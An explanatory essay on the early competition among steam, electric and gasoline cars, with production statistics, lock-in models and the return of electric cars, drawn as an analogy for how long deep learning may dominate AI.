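# The gasoline engine's century of dominance, the return of the electric car, and what they suggest about how long deep learning will last

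## What does it mean for one technology to dominate, and why compare engines with AI?

The gasoline car, whose engine burns fuel inside its own cylinders, had almost no serious competition on the road for most of the twentieth century. But in 1900, the year of the first official American count, manufacturers built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 gasoline cars, according to *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014), an economic history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Two years later gasoline led. By 1914 electric cars had lost nearly all their market, and for decades afterwards they survived mainly as golf carts and forklifts.

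Electric cars are now regaining market share. They made up a quarter of new-car sales worldwide in 2025, according to *Global EV Outlook 2026*, the yearly survey by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Their stock share, the percentage of all cars on the road, is far lower than this sales share, at about 5% by the IEA's estimate, because people keep cars for many years.

Informed people misjudged both the rise of gasoline cars and the return of electric ones. The historian David Kirsch told Rhodes that leading engineers in 1900 would probably have expected gasoline cars to remain a sideline with perhaps 2% of the market, though this is his guess, since no one surveyed them. In the same 2014 article, Rhodes reported that Bill Reinert, a retired Toyota technology manager, expected the market for electric cars to stay small.

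This history interests people who try to forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI), because nearly all leading AI systems are now based on a single approach, deep learning. They want to know how long its dominance will last and what could end it.

The early dates in the timeline below come from two other histories, Guarnieri (2022) on rechargeable batteries and Shubov's *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) on engines.

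| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot builds the first steam car | Shubov |
| 1859 | Gaston Planté develops the lead-acid battery | Guarnieri |
| 1885 | First gasoline car | Shubov |
| 1900 | Steam and electric cars each outnumber gasoline cars in American production | Rhodes |
| 1902 | A trade journal reports gasoline in the lead | Rhodes |
| 1908 | Ford starts selling the Model T, for about $850 | Rhodes |
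| 1912 | Cadillac sells cars with an electric starter | Rhodes |
| 1960s–1970s | Pollution and an energy crisis revive interest in electric cars | Rhodes |
| 1991 | Sony brings the lithium-ion battery to market | IEA |
| 1996 | General Motors begins leasing its electric EV1, and later scraps it | Rhodes |
| 1997 | Nissan's Prairie Joy is the first car with lithium-ion batteries | IEA |
| 2008, 2010 | Tesla Roadster; Nissan Leaf, the first electric car to pass 100,000 sales | IEA |
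| 2017 | Sales of cars with only an engine peak | IEA |
| 2025 | Electric cars reach 25% of world sales | IEA |

The rise has not been perfectly smooth. The share was 24% in the first half of 2026, though the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) projects 29% for the full year.

### Three ways to drive a car

In a steam car the fire is outside the engine. A burner heats water in a boiler, and the steam expands in a cylinder and pushes a piston, which turns the wheels. Engineers knew steam engines well by 1900, since they had powered trains and ships for decades.

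A gasoline engine moves the fire into the cylinder. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Internal Combustion Engine Basics* describes the chain: burning gases expand against a piston, the piston rotates a crankshaft, and gears carry the motion to the wheels. Most such engines work in four strokes. The piston draws in air and fuel, compresses the mixture, takes the push when a spark ignites it, and drives out the exhaust. Because the cycle depends on a piston already in motion, something else has to turn the engine first. In early cars that was the driver with a hand crank, which was hard work and dangerous. (A diesel engine ignites its fuel by compression, without a spark. "Gasoline car" covers diesels too from here on, except where the difference matters.)

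The electric car is the simplest of the three. A battery sends current through a motor, and magnetic forces in the motor turn a shaft. The motor pulls hard from a standstill. When the driver brakes, the wheels turn the motor, which works as a generator and puts some of the energy back into the battery, a process called regenerative braking.

A hybrid has both an engine and an electric motor, and a plug-in hybrid can also be charged from the grid. Current statistics on "electric cars" include battery-electric cars, which have no engine, and plug-in hybrids, but not conventional hybrids. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Battery Electric Cars Work?* makes the same distinction.

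### What a kilogram of fuel or battery can do

The electric car's main handicap has always been energy density, the energy stored in each kilogram or liter of fuel or battery. The Open University's *Transport and Sustainability* puts gasoline at 12,400 watt-hours per kilogram. Guarnieri gives 30 to 40 for today's lead-acid batteries. According to the IEA, the best current lithium-ion cells reach 205 with lithium iron phosphate (LFP), the cheaper chemistry, and 265 with chemistries based on nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC). On these raw figures, gasoline stores more than 300 times as much energy per kilogram as lead-acid batteries and about 47 times as much as the best lithium-ion cells.

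The raw numbers overstate gasoline's advantage, because an engine wastes most of its fuel's energy as heat. *Where the Energy Goes*, a guide that Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs for the U.S. government, estimates that only 16% to 25% of the energy in gasoline reaches the wheels in mixed driving. For electric cars, it estimates 65% to 69% of the energy drawn from the wall plug, after a charging loss of about 10%. Roughly three quarters of the energy already in the battery reaches the wheels. The following comparison assumes 20% for gasoline and 75% for batteries.

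| | Stored (Wh/kg) | At the wheels (Wh/kg) | Gasoline's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 12,400 | about 2,500 | |
| Lead-acid battery | 30–40 | 23–30 | 80 to 110 times |
| Lithium-ion cell, LFP | 205 | about 155 | 16 times |
| Lithium-ion cell, NMC | 265 | about 200 | 12 to 13 times |

Regenerative braking, which the table leaves out, narrows the gap to about tenfold for the best cells. Other estimates of gasoline's usable energy are lower. A battery-chemistry paper, *Flexible High Lithium‐Ion Conducting PEO‐Based Solid Polymer Electrolyte with Liquid Plasticizers*, puts it at about 1,700 watt-hours per kilogram in a car.

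These figures are approximate. The lithium-ion figures are for bare cells, without the casing and cooling of a finished pack, and Guarnieri's lead-acid figure counts only the active materials. The batteries of 1900 were also worse than today's lead-acid batteries. An article reprinted in Resilience's *The status quo of electric cars* gives them 10 to 15 watt-hours per kilogram, which would put gasoline more than 200 times ahead, though a magazine article is weak evidence for such a figure. The weight of the machinery, however, narrows gasoline's advantage. *Comparing the Powertrain Energy Densities of Electric and Gasoline Vehicles* (2016) objects that the usual comparison ignores the mass of the powertrain, and an engine with its gearbox and exhaust generally weighs more than an electric motor.

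The average battery-electric car sold in China carries a little under 60 kilowatt-hours. Storing 60 kilowatt-hours takes about 290 kilograms of LFP cells, or 1.5 to 2 tonnes of lead-acid batteries, which is more than many whole cars weigh. About 18 kilograms (25 liters) of gasoline would deliver the same energy to the wheels. Batteries never came close to matching gasoline's energy per kilogram, but they only had to improve until a car could carry enough of them for a long drive. An average SUV with lithium-ion batteries now goes 400 to 600 kilometers on a charge, compared with about 65 to 100 kilometers (40 to 60 miles) for an electric car of 1900.

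### The vocabulary of dominance

Energy density helps explain why gasoline won, but it is less useful for explaining why the whole industry then organized itself around one kind of car, or why that arrangement lasted so long. Economists and historians of technology have a set of terms for explaining both.

A dominant design is the product form that most makers and buyers settle on after a period of competing forms. Mobile phones once came with hinges, sliding covers or small keyboards, but nearly all are now flat touchscreens. A paradigm is broader. It is a shared way of building a kind of technology, with standard problems and methods. In the paradigm of film photography, engineers worked on emulsions and developing chemicals. Much of that expertise was no longer useful when digital cameras arrived, even though cameras still looked much the same. An incumbent is the technology that holds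 a market, and a challenger is one that tries to take it.

Dominant technologies often benefit from what economists call increasing returns, which means they become more attractive to new users as more people use them. A messaging app, for example, becomes more useful when your friends join. The economic historian Douglas Puffert distinguishes two sources of this effect. Makers learn as they produce more, so the product gets cheaper or better, and users benefit directly from one another. Much of the benefit also comes through complementary infrastructure, meaning whatever a technology needs around it to be useful. A washing machine needs running water and a drain, cars need filling stations or chargers, and AI needs data centers and a great deal of electricity.

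Where such effects are strong, small early events can matter for a very long time. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on earlier events and not only on present costs and merits. Puffert gives the example of railways. More than half of the world's routes use a track width of 4 feet 8½ inches, which George Stephenson took from the horse-drawn coal carts he knew near Newcastle. Engineers have usually preferred a broader track, but each new line had to connect with its neighbors. Batteries are a more recent example. Sony's first lithium-ion cells were cylinders, like the alkaline batteries before them. According to the IEA, Japanese makers still concentrate on that shape, while Korean firms that grew up supplying smartphones chose flat pouches.

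Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which switching has become so difficult that a technology stays in use even where a rival might serve as well or better. The standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. The economist Paul David argued that typing schools taught QWERTY first, that offices then bought the machines their typists knew, and that the rival Dvorak layout never had a chance despite being faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the evidence for Dvorak and found it poor; the ergonomic studies they cite give it an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. If they are right, typists stay with QWERTY because the gain from switching wouldn't justify retraining. A technology's survival can't settle such a dispute, because it could survive whether its users were trapped or satisfied. The economist W. Brian Arthur built a well-known model in which chance early adoptions decide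 the winner, but evidence about cars is needed to tell whether gasoline's victory fits it.

### Deep learning as an incumbent

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data and computation. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have many billions of them. In training, a program gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After a huge number of repetitions, the network can do things that no programmer wrote rules for. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is one type of neural network. It uses an operation called attention to calculate how much each word in a passage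 should affect the interpretation of the others. In training it handles all the words at once, which suits chips that run many calculations in parallel. Most leading AI models are transformers.

"The end of the current paradigm" can therefore mean different things. Replacing the transformer with another kind of neural network would be like moving from gasoline to diesel, which changes the parts but keeps the same industry and most of the same skills. Replacing deep learning itself would be more like moving from engines to batteries. Abandoning large-scale learning from data altogether would be an even deeper change.

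People who plan for advanced AI care about the difference because much safety work is designed for one kind of system. Some researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal numbers. Others monitor the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. If developers built the most powerful systems some other way, those methods might not apply. Tests for dangerous behavior, security around the machines and laws that bind developers would probably carry over better. Similarly, a battery-electric car still needs seat belts but has no use for a catalytic converter. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, has argued that the current paradigm will continue for now. The less certain that is, the stronger the case for putting some effort into safety measures that don't depend on it.

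The car's history is much better evidence about what ends a technology's dominance than about how long dominance lasts. The engineers Kirsch describes were waiting in 1900 for a breakthrough in batteries, and in 1901 Thomas Edison announced that a better battery was nearly ready. The engineers had correctly identified what the electric car lacked, but the breakthrough came about a century later than they expected.

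A single case can suggest mechanisms of this kind to look for elsewhere, but it cannot show how long dominance usually lasts or how often a displaced technology returns. Gasoline's hundred years are one observation, and the case attracts attention partly because gasoline dominated for so long and the electric car came back. The steam car also lost to gasoline, at about the same time, and has not returned.

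## Who led the car market around 1900, and how did gasoline overtake?

Steam cars led, with electric cars close behind. The first American count of car production, usually called the 1900 census, found 4,192 new cars, of which 40% were steam, 38% electric and 22% gasoline. Rhodes reports that 109 manufacturers built these cars, an average of 38 each. Steam's lead depended heavily on one manufacturer, Locomobile, which built 1,600 steam cars in 1900, according to *Why Internal Combustion?* in the magazine Invention & Technology.

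These percentages are shares of one year's production, not of all the cars on the road. The year is slightly uncertain. The Census Bureau's *Automobiles Including Bodies and Parts* (1922), which compares the early counts, places the first count in 1899. It also lists only 57 establishments for that year, probably because it leaves out firms that built a few cars alongside another main product.

### The 33,842 electric cars

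A much larger number circulates widely. CleanTechnica's *38% Of American Cars Were Electric In 1900* (2018) counts 33,842 electric cars in the United States in 1900, and Farrand (2022) repeats the figure in a guest article for an energy-efficiency site.

The figure of 33,842 electric cars can't be right. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) gives 8,000 registered cars of all kinds in 1900, and only 32,920 in 1903. The agency warns that its series includes many estimates. But if 33,842 electric cars had made up 38% of the total, the country would have had about 89,000 cars, eleven times the official figure. At the production rate in the census, American factories would have needed more than 21 years to build 33,842 electric cars.

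The number fits the early 1910s much better. CleanTechnica also gives a figure of 38,843 for 1912, which differs from the supposed 1900 figure in only two digits. Hugh P. MacConnell, a British trade writer, estimated in 1913 that Americans had about 20,000 private electric cars and 10,000 electric commercial vehicles. Somebody probably attached a count from around that time to the wrong year, though it isn't clear who or when.

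Another common error is to apply the 38% share to a whole decade. Origins' *The Jeantaud Electric Car Land Speed Record*, an article from Ohio State University, says electric cars held that share from 1900 to 1910. Later censuses rule this out. The gasoline shares below come from the Census Bureau, except in the first row. The electric share for 1904 is based on the 1,425 electric cars reported in *Automobile Industry*, a newspaper summary of that year's census, and the steam share is the remainder after gasoline and electric.

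| Year | Cars built in the United States | Gasoline | Electric | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 or 1900 | 4,192 | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| 1904 | more than 21,000 | 86% | about 7% | about 7% |
| 1909 | 126,593 | 95.1% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 1914 | about 569,000 | 99.1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1919 | about 1.68 million | 99.8% | under 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Electric car production slipped from 1,575 to 1,425 between the first two counts, then rose to 3,826 in 1909. Steam car production also grew, from 1,681 to 2,374. Both still lost market share because nearly all the new buyers chose gasoline.

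### The three cars as a buyer met them

No one type of car was clearly the best in 1900. Steam, electric and gasoline cars each had a serious drawback, and how much it mattered depended on what the owner wanted the car for.

| | Steam | Electric | Gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Up to 20 minutes to raise steam | Immediate | Hand crank |
| Distance | About 100 miles between water stops | 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads | The longest of the three |
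| Refueling | Fuel, plus about as much water | Many hours of charging | Fuel from existing kerosene and gasoline dealers |
| Noise and smell | Less vibration than gasoline | Quiet and odorless | Noisy, smelly and prone to shake |
| Work for the driver | Constant attention to the boiler | Very little | Clutch, gears and frequent adjustments |

The electric car was by far the easiest to use. American Heritage quotes a *Scientific American* writer who marveled in 1900 that it needed "only two points of attention". The driver steered with a tiller and pushed or pulled a lever to change speed.

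Gasoline cars were harder to operate. Before turning the crank, the driver had to retard the spark, or set it to fire later in the piston's stroke. If he forgot, the engine could kick back and break his arm. The engine gave useful power only within a narrow range of speeds, so the car also needed a clutch and a gearbox to match the engine to the wheels. Steam and electric cars could do without most of this machinery.

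Steam cars had simple, strong engines, but a boiler small enough for a car held little steam in reserve, so the driver had to keep watching the water level and pressure. Starting a Stanley, the best-known make, meant working thirteen valves, levers, handles and pumps, according to Invention & Technology. Most early steam cars also released their used steam into the air, so they kept running out of water. Drivers refilled at streams or town horse troughs, as a photograph in the Henry Ford museum's *Steam Cars* collection illustrates.

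Everyday electric cars were slow. CleanTechnica describes a 1904 model, priced at $1,600, that reached 13 miles per hour and ran for 40 miles on a charge. By 1910 the better ones reached 25 miles per hour and had a range of 75 miles. Electric motors could already drive a car much faster, and electric cars held the world speed record at the end of the 1890s, first at 39 and then at almost 66 miles per hour. But a record attempt lasted only moments, while in ordinary driving the battery had to last all day, and it already made up about 40% of the vehicle's weight.

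In a city these limits often didn't matter. Invention & Technology estimates that 98% of car trips in the first years of the century covered less than 60 miles. It also describes a 1908 race in Philadelphia designed to resemble a round of shopping and social calls. A woman in a Studebaker electric with a top speed of 17 miles per hour challenged the owner of a powerful gasoline car. Each had to stop 25 times in ten miles. The gasoline driver had to crank the engine again after every stop, and the electric car won by ten minutes.

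Electric cars were less practical for long trips. Oliver Fritchle, who built electric cars in Denver, drove one 1,800 miles from Lincoln, Nebraska, to New York. He averaged nearly 90 miles per charge, an impressive range for the time, but the trip took 29 days, about 21 of them spent driving. He used roughly one charge per driving day, whereas a gasoline driver could buy another can of fuel and keep going.

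Rich households could avoid the choice by owning more than one kind of car. When President Taft motorized the White House in 1909, he bought one steam car, two gasoline cars and an electric, according to The Henry Ford's *Electric Cars for Well-to-do Women*.

### What experts expected

People in the trade saw electricity as the natural next step. Electric streetcars had spread through American cities since 1888, when Richmond, Virginia, opened its system. David Kirsch told Rhodes that people expected the next decade to bring the same technology "off the rails".

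Opinion was probably less one-sided than Kirsch's guess of 2% for gasoline implies. The IEEE History Center's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars*, an exhibit by the main professional association of electrical engineers, says the industry expected all three types to have a place. Roos (2024) recounts in *Electric Vehicles Have Been Around Since the 19th Century* that all three were on display at the first American automobile show, which opened in New York in November 1900.

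How manufacturers spent their money is probably a better guide than later recollections. Albert Pope, the country's largest bicycle maker, also became its largest car maker in the late 1890s. He doubted anyone would agree to "sit over an explosion", and Clemson University's *The Automobile* reports that his company built 500 electric carriages but only 40 gasoline ones in two years. But the company that took over Pope's car business in 1899 also bought George Selden's patent on the gasoline car. The historian John Rae, whom Rhodes quotes, considered this a sensible precaution when nobody could predict how the technology would develop. Investors seem to have favored electricity while knowing they might be wrong.

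### How gasoline took the lead

The Electric Vehicle Company, which bought Selden's patent, was the largest electric car venture of this period. It grew out of a New York taxi business that started with 12 electric cabs in 1897 and had 62 within a year. Its promoters wanted to control city transport across the United States with a fleet of 12,000 cabs. They put about 2,000 into service, which was still more electric vehicles than the whole country built in the census year.

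The cabs were clumsy and costly to run. Rae wrote that their batteries weighed a ton and that workers had to swap them after every trip. When the losses became public, journalists nicknamed the company the "Lead Cab Trust". It defaulted on its debts in 1907.

Many people took the default as proof that electric vehicles didn't work. Kirsch and Mom (2002) dispute this in *Visions of Transportation*, using new archival evidence. They place the company in a long tradition of centrally managed city transport that included streetcars. Kirsch attributes much of the failure to the company's business model, because it sold rides from a central fleet while the market was moving toward privately owned cars. He adds that the failure discouraged electric vehicle projects for years. That may well be true, but the default can't explain gasoline's rise, because gasoline cars had already been ahead for about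 five years. Only the company's earlier troubles could have contributed.

Thomas Edison may have hurt the electric car by promising a better battery than he could deliver. In 1901 he promised one that used nickel and iron in an alkaline liquid, instead of the standard lead in acid. It had a false start in 1903, and by 1908 one exasperated journalist was calling Edison's promises "a real joke". The battery that reached the market in 1909 was better than the lead-acid battery but more expensive, and it fell far short of what he had led people to expect.

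Kirsch argues that the announcement itself reduced sales of electric cars. A much better battery was supposedly coming soon, so buying an electric car with the old kind seemed foolish, and some people waited while others bought gasoline cars. The production figures are consistent with this, since output of electric cars fell slightly between the first census and 1904 while the total market grew about fivefold. But they are equally consistent with buyers never having wanted electric cars. Without records of buyers' reasons, it is hard to say how large the effect was.

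In September 1902 the trade journal *Motor World* published the results of the first census and said that the figures were already out of date. It wrote that gasoline "undoubtedly leads in the total output" of the three types. Rhodes quotes no production figures for 1902, so the size of the lead is unknown, but gasoline's 86% share in 1904 leaves little doubt that the journal was right.

Price does not explain the shift well. Electric cars cost more than gasoline cars in 1900, but nearly all buyers were rich. Rhodes argues that they cared far more about touring the countryside than about short trips in town. A car that handled 98% of trips could still be wrong for someone who bought it mainly for the other 2%. Gasoline cars were the best choice for touring because they were faster than electric cars, went much farther, and used fuel that dealers across the country already sold. The roads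 outside cities were terrible, but these owners considered a difficult journey part of the fun.

Volume production doesn't explain the shift to gasoline either, at least not at first. Locomobile, the first maker to produce cars in large numbers, built steam cars. The gasoline equivalent was the low-priced Oldsmobile. Olds Motor Works built more than 5,000 cars in 1904, more than all American makers of steam and electric cars combined. Baker, a specialist in electric cars, was building about 400 a year by 1905, according to The Henry Ford's *Electrics and Hybrids*. Oldsmobile accounted for nearly a quarter of American production, but gasoline would still have led without it, with about four fifths of the remaining market.

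### The Model T and the electric starter

Most of the shift to gasoline happened before Henry Ford's Model T and the electric starter, which popular histories often credit for it. Gasoline's share rose by 64 percentage points between the first census and 1904, by 9 points in the next five years, and by 4 in the five years after that.

Ford cut the Model T's price from about $850 in 1908 to $600 in 1912, while electric cars were becoming more expensive. The average electric car cost $2,800 in 1913, more than four times as much as a Model T, according to Invention & Technology. Better batteries accounted for part of the increase, but the magazine attributes most of it to how electric car makers saw their customers. The makers sold to a small, wealthy market, much of it women, and competed on upholstery and coachwork. One manufacturer boasted that its factory had little use for uneducated workers,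 while Ford was showing how profitable mass production could be.

Gasoline cars already led among rich hobbyists, and the Model T gave them control of a mass market. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the number of registered cars rose from 194,400 in 1908 to about 900,000 in 1912 and 4.7 million in 1917. New gasoline cars outnumbered new electric cars by about 13 to 1 in 1904 and by 31 to 1 in 1909. Electric car makers never built more than 6,000 cars in a year. Detroit Electric, which lasted the longest, built 13,000 between 1907 and 1939. Stanley built 730 steam cars in 1917, fewer than Ford built in a morning, and closed in 1924.

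The electric starter came later still, in 1912, when Cadillac began selling cars with Charles Kettering's small electric motor, which turned the engine until it ran by itself. The starter replaced hand cranking, the gasoline car's most unpleasant feature, and so removed one of the best reasons to buy an electric. Gasoline cars now contained so much electrical equipment that in 1913 a trade magazine for electric vehicles joked that they had more of it than any real electric car, according to the IEEE History Center.

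In 1909, 95% of new American cars already ran on gasoline, and their owners started almost all of them by hand. Invention & Technology therefore seems to overstate the starter's role when it describes it as necessary for gasoline's final success. Matt Anderson, a curator at the Henry Ford Museum, calls the starter the "last nail" in the coffins of the electric car and the steamer, which fits the evidence better. The starter probably won over some of the remaining buyers, particularly those who had chosen electric cars to avoid the crank.

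Some experts still expected the electric car to recover. In 1914, when gasoline cars made up 99% of production, the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz predicted that a million electric cars would be on American roads within ten years. He reasoned that speed and range would matter less once the car was a practical tool rather than a sporting toy. In 1917 the country had fewer than 50,000 electric cars, about 1% of all its cars.

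### Britain and France

There is less evidence for Europe, but electric cars seem to have had less success there. Origins describes France as the leading car producer at the end of the nineteenth century, and French engineers built some of the fastest early electric cars. Kirsch and Mom note that London and Paris also had electric taxi companies similar to the American one. By 1913, however, MacConnell was trying to explain to British readers why battery vehicles were common in the United States but had met with "negligible success" in Britain.

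The cost of fuel doesn't easily explain the difference. At about the same time, a writer in Commercial Motor, a British trade journal, complained that petrol cost tenpence a gallon and was rising, while electricity became cheaper every year. Those prices should have made Britain a good market for electric vehicles. The same writer observed that even the large American users, such as breweries and department stores, ran electric trucks alongside gasoline ones. The breweries used the gasoline trucks to carry five or six tons of beer over bad roads to outlying districts.

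## Would gasoline have won in any case?

Gasoline would probably have won anyway, at least in most of the market. Gasoline cars took the lead while most car makers were still small and most buyers were rich hobbyists, and they went on to win in every large car-making country, so a single stroke of luck is an unlikely cause. It is much less certain that electric cars had to disappear from the cities too.

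There is no consensus on why gasoline won, the economic historian Josef Taalbi writes in *Electric cars were once marketed as ‘women’s cars’*. Some people think gasoline got slightly ahead by chance and its lead then reinforced itself. Others think the gasoline engine was the better machine for the job. Taalbi blames the slow spread of electricity. These explanations have different implications for whether a dominant technology must be the best one available.

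### How a small lead can decide a market

The argument from chance relies on W. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody cares which side of the road to drive on. At first drivers choose more or less at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else has good reason to join it. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and it need not be better than the other.

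Technologies with increasing returns can behave the same way. In Arthur's model, people replace their horse-drawn vehicles one at a time. Each person chooses one of two new technologies and keeps it.

To apply this to cars, suppose buyers choose between gasoline and electric, and that half want to tour the countryside and half want to drive in town. Let *G* and *E* be the numbers of people who have already bought gasoline and electric cars.

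| | Value of a gasoline car | Value of an electric car |
|---|---|---|
| To a touring buyer | *a* + *rG* | *b* + *rE* |
| To a town buyer | *c* + *sG* | *d* + *sE* |

The letters *a* to *d* represent fixed preferences. Touring buyers naturally prefer gasoline, so *a* is greater than *b*, and town buyers naturally prefer electric, so *d* is greater than *c*. The letters *r* and *s* represent how much each earlier sale adds to the value of the next car.

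A town buyer switches to gasoline when *c* + *sG* > *d* + *sE*, or equivalently when *G* − *E* > (*d* − *c*)/*s*. Gasoline's lead must exceed the strength of his preference for electric divided by the value to him of each earlier sale. Similarly, a touring buyer switches to electric when *E* − *G* > (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

Suppose each group prefers its favorite type by 2 points, and each earlier sale of a type adds 0.1 points to its appeal. A lead of 20 sales adds 2 points, which only cancels the other group's preference. At a lead of 21, everyone buys the leading type, so the lead can only grow, and the market has locked in.

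Which type first reaches a lead of 21 depends on the order in which people happen to need a new vehicle. If the next buyer is equally likely to come from either group, the lead rises or falls by one with each sale, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. Reaching a lead of 21 takes 441 buyers on average, because the square of the lead grows by an average of one per sale and the market locks in when the square reaches 21 × 21, or 441. The split at that point might be 231 to 210, which would look like an even contest.

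With these numbers each type wins half the time. Stronger preferences improve a technology's odds but don't guarantee that it wins. If town buyers preferred electric cars by only 1 point, gasoline would need a lead of 11 to win them over, while electric would still need a lead of 21 to win the touring buyers. Gasoline would then win 21 times out of 32, or about 66% of the time. (The general formula in the 1983 paper seems to give these odds the wrong way round.)

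### What a challenger would need

After lock-in, every sale adds to gasoline's lead, and the electric car can recover only by improving enough to offset it. Town buyers are easier to win back than touring buyers because they still have their 2-point preference for electric.

| Gasoline's lead in cars sold | Improvement needed to win back town buyers | Improvement needed to win everyone |
|---|---|---|
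| 21 | more than 0.1 | more than 4.1 |
| 100 | more than 8 | more than 12 |
| 1,000 | more than 98 | more than 102 |
| 10,000 | more than 998 | more than 1,002 |

At the moment of lock-in, a tiny improvement or subsidy would still bring the town buyers back. Once the lead reaches 10,000 cars, the improvement would have to be about 500 times as large as the preference that originally divided the two groups. Arthur therefore argues that the timing of government support matters so much in such markets. A small subsidy can decide the outcome at the start but does nothing for a technology that has already lost.

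The growing barrier depends on the strong assumption that the ten-thousandth sale improves the product as much as the tenth did. If improvement instead stops after the first 100 sales of each type, earlier sales never add more than 10 points. An electric car with no earlier sales would then need an advantage of more than 8 points to win the town buyers and more than 12 to win everyone, whether gasoline had sold a thousand cars or a million. If electric cars had also passed 100 sales, the two effects would cancel and each group would return to its natural preference.

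Arthur says two technologies can share a market when their returns level off. He also gives an example of sharing that has a different cause. Two types of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted until the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could handle a wider range of cotton, so manufacturers with access to different cotton chose different machines.

### Does the model fit the history of cars?

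The model shows only that chance could have picked the winner. Arthur wrote in 1983 that no one had yet shown whether real economies work this way. Buyers in the model can't wait for a better product, whereas Kirsch argues that Edison's promises made some people put off buying an electric car. The model also doesn't allow anyone to cut prices or buy up patents, as real car companies did.

In Arthur's account, gasoline gained its decisive advantage between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline models were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to gasoline and increased its lead.

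The production figures don't support the idea that an early lead locked in gasoline. American factories still built far more steam cars than gasoline cars in the census year. James Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* reports that 8 American firms started making steam cars in 1898 and 34 did in 1901, so steam was still attracting more manufacturers several years after it had supposedly lost. Locomobile was building its steam car in greater numbers than any gasoline model of the time, but steam then collapsed, and only 6 firms started making steam cars in 1904. If a lead in production had been enough to lock in a technology, Americans would have ended up with steam cars.

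Arthur's supporters could reply that counting only American cars is a mistake. France built about 5,800 cars in 1900, more than the United States did, and most of them had gasoline engines. American makers could learn from French cars, so gasoline may already have led in worldwide experience. This defense of the model is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the French had chosen gasoline.

### The closing of the horse troughs

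In 1914, an outbreak of hoof-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, briefly closed the public horse troughs where steam car drivers refilled with water. According to one colorful story, this chance event ruined the steam car's prospects against gasoline.

The outbreak came about twelve years too late to do that. Gasoline cars led American production by 1902 and made up 86% of it by 1904. Foreman-Peck gives a higher share for 1904, counting all but 300 of 21,692 cars as gasoline. That is hard to reconcile with the 1,425 electric cars in that year's census, but on either count steam had lost nearly all its market a decade before the troughs closed.

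By then manufacturers also had a solution to the water problem: a condenser, which cooled used steam back into water so the car could reuse it. White, one of the better-known makers, adopted condensers for its steam cars. In an American trial in May 1902, its three entries used between 6 and 10 gallons of water per 100 miles, while other steam cars used 80 to 115. Condensers made a car more expensive, and the closure may well have hurt the few steam car makers still in business. But any accident that decided the contest must have happened much earlier.

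### Was gasoline the better machine?

Foreman-Peck argues that gasoline's win can be explained without a historical accident. He compares the four main car-making countries, which had different roads, laws and fuel prices. The table shows what kind of car new manufacturers in each country chose to build between 1895 and 1904.

| | New makers | Gasoline | Steam | Electric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 630 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
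| Britain | 334 | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| France | 322 | 91% | 3% | 7% |
| Germany | 94 | 85% | 2% | 13% |

These are counts of firms, so a workshop that built three cars counts as much as Locomobile. Even so, most new makers in each of the four countries chose gasoline, including in the United States, where steam and electric cars were most popular.

Foreman-Peck uses this agreement as evidence that the outcome wasn't due to chance. He calculates that with even odds of dominating each country, steam would have failed in all four only 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

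This calculation is weaker than it looks because it treats the four countries as independent. Foreman-Peck's own examples show American manufacturers learning from Europe. Pierce Arrow copied one of its more successful gasoline cars from a European design, and in 1905 Henry Ford studied a part from a crashed French car to find out why it was so light and strong. If the other countries were partly following France, their choices are closer to one coin toss than to four. The calculation also assumes that steam had an even chance in each country. If its chance were one in five, it would lose in all four 41% of the time.

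Foreman-Peck's evidence on performance is more persuasive. The French held public road races from the mid-1890s, so engineers and buyers could see how quickly each type of car was improving. Finishers averaged 11.8 miles per hour over 744 miles in June 1895 and 26.5 miles per hour over 1,440 miles in July 1899. Nearly all of these finishers had gasoline engines. Only two steam vehicles finished any of the races he lists. One was the slowest finisher in 1895 and the other was the fastest in 1897, which suggests that steam cars could be fast but often broke down.

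Foreman-Peck thinks steam did better in the United States because fuel was cheap there. The light steam cars of 1900 burned gasoline under their boilers and used about twice as much of it as gasoline cars did. In the 1902 American trial, steam cars averaged 8.4 miles per gallon and gasoline cars 16.1. Gasoline cost 11 to 14 cents a gallon in the United States and perhaps double that in Britain, France and Germany. Buyers who accepted the higher fuel use got a simpler car at a lower price. The average American steam car cost $682 in 1900, compared with $938 for a gasoline car and $1,822 for an electric.

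Fuel prices help explain why Americans bought more steam cars than Europeans did, but they can't explain why Americans gave up steam so quickly. On Foreman-Peck's averages, a steam car burned about 5.7 extra gallons every 100 miles, which cost an American driver roughly 70 cents. The extra fuel would have used up the $256 saved on the purchase after about 36,000 miles. That is 6 to 12 years of driving at the 3,000 to 6,000 miles a year assumed in a British engineer's cost estimates from 1900. The calculation is rough, since it ignores repairs and compares cars of different sizes. Still, American buyers turned away from steam within about four years, so they must have had other reasons.

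Reliability and convenience are more likely reasons, though in a 650-mile British reliability trial in 1902, steam cars scored only about 3.5% fewer marks than gasoline cars in the price classes Foreman-Peck compares. The marks don't measure how much attention a boiler needed in everyday use.

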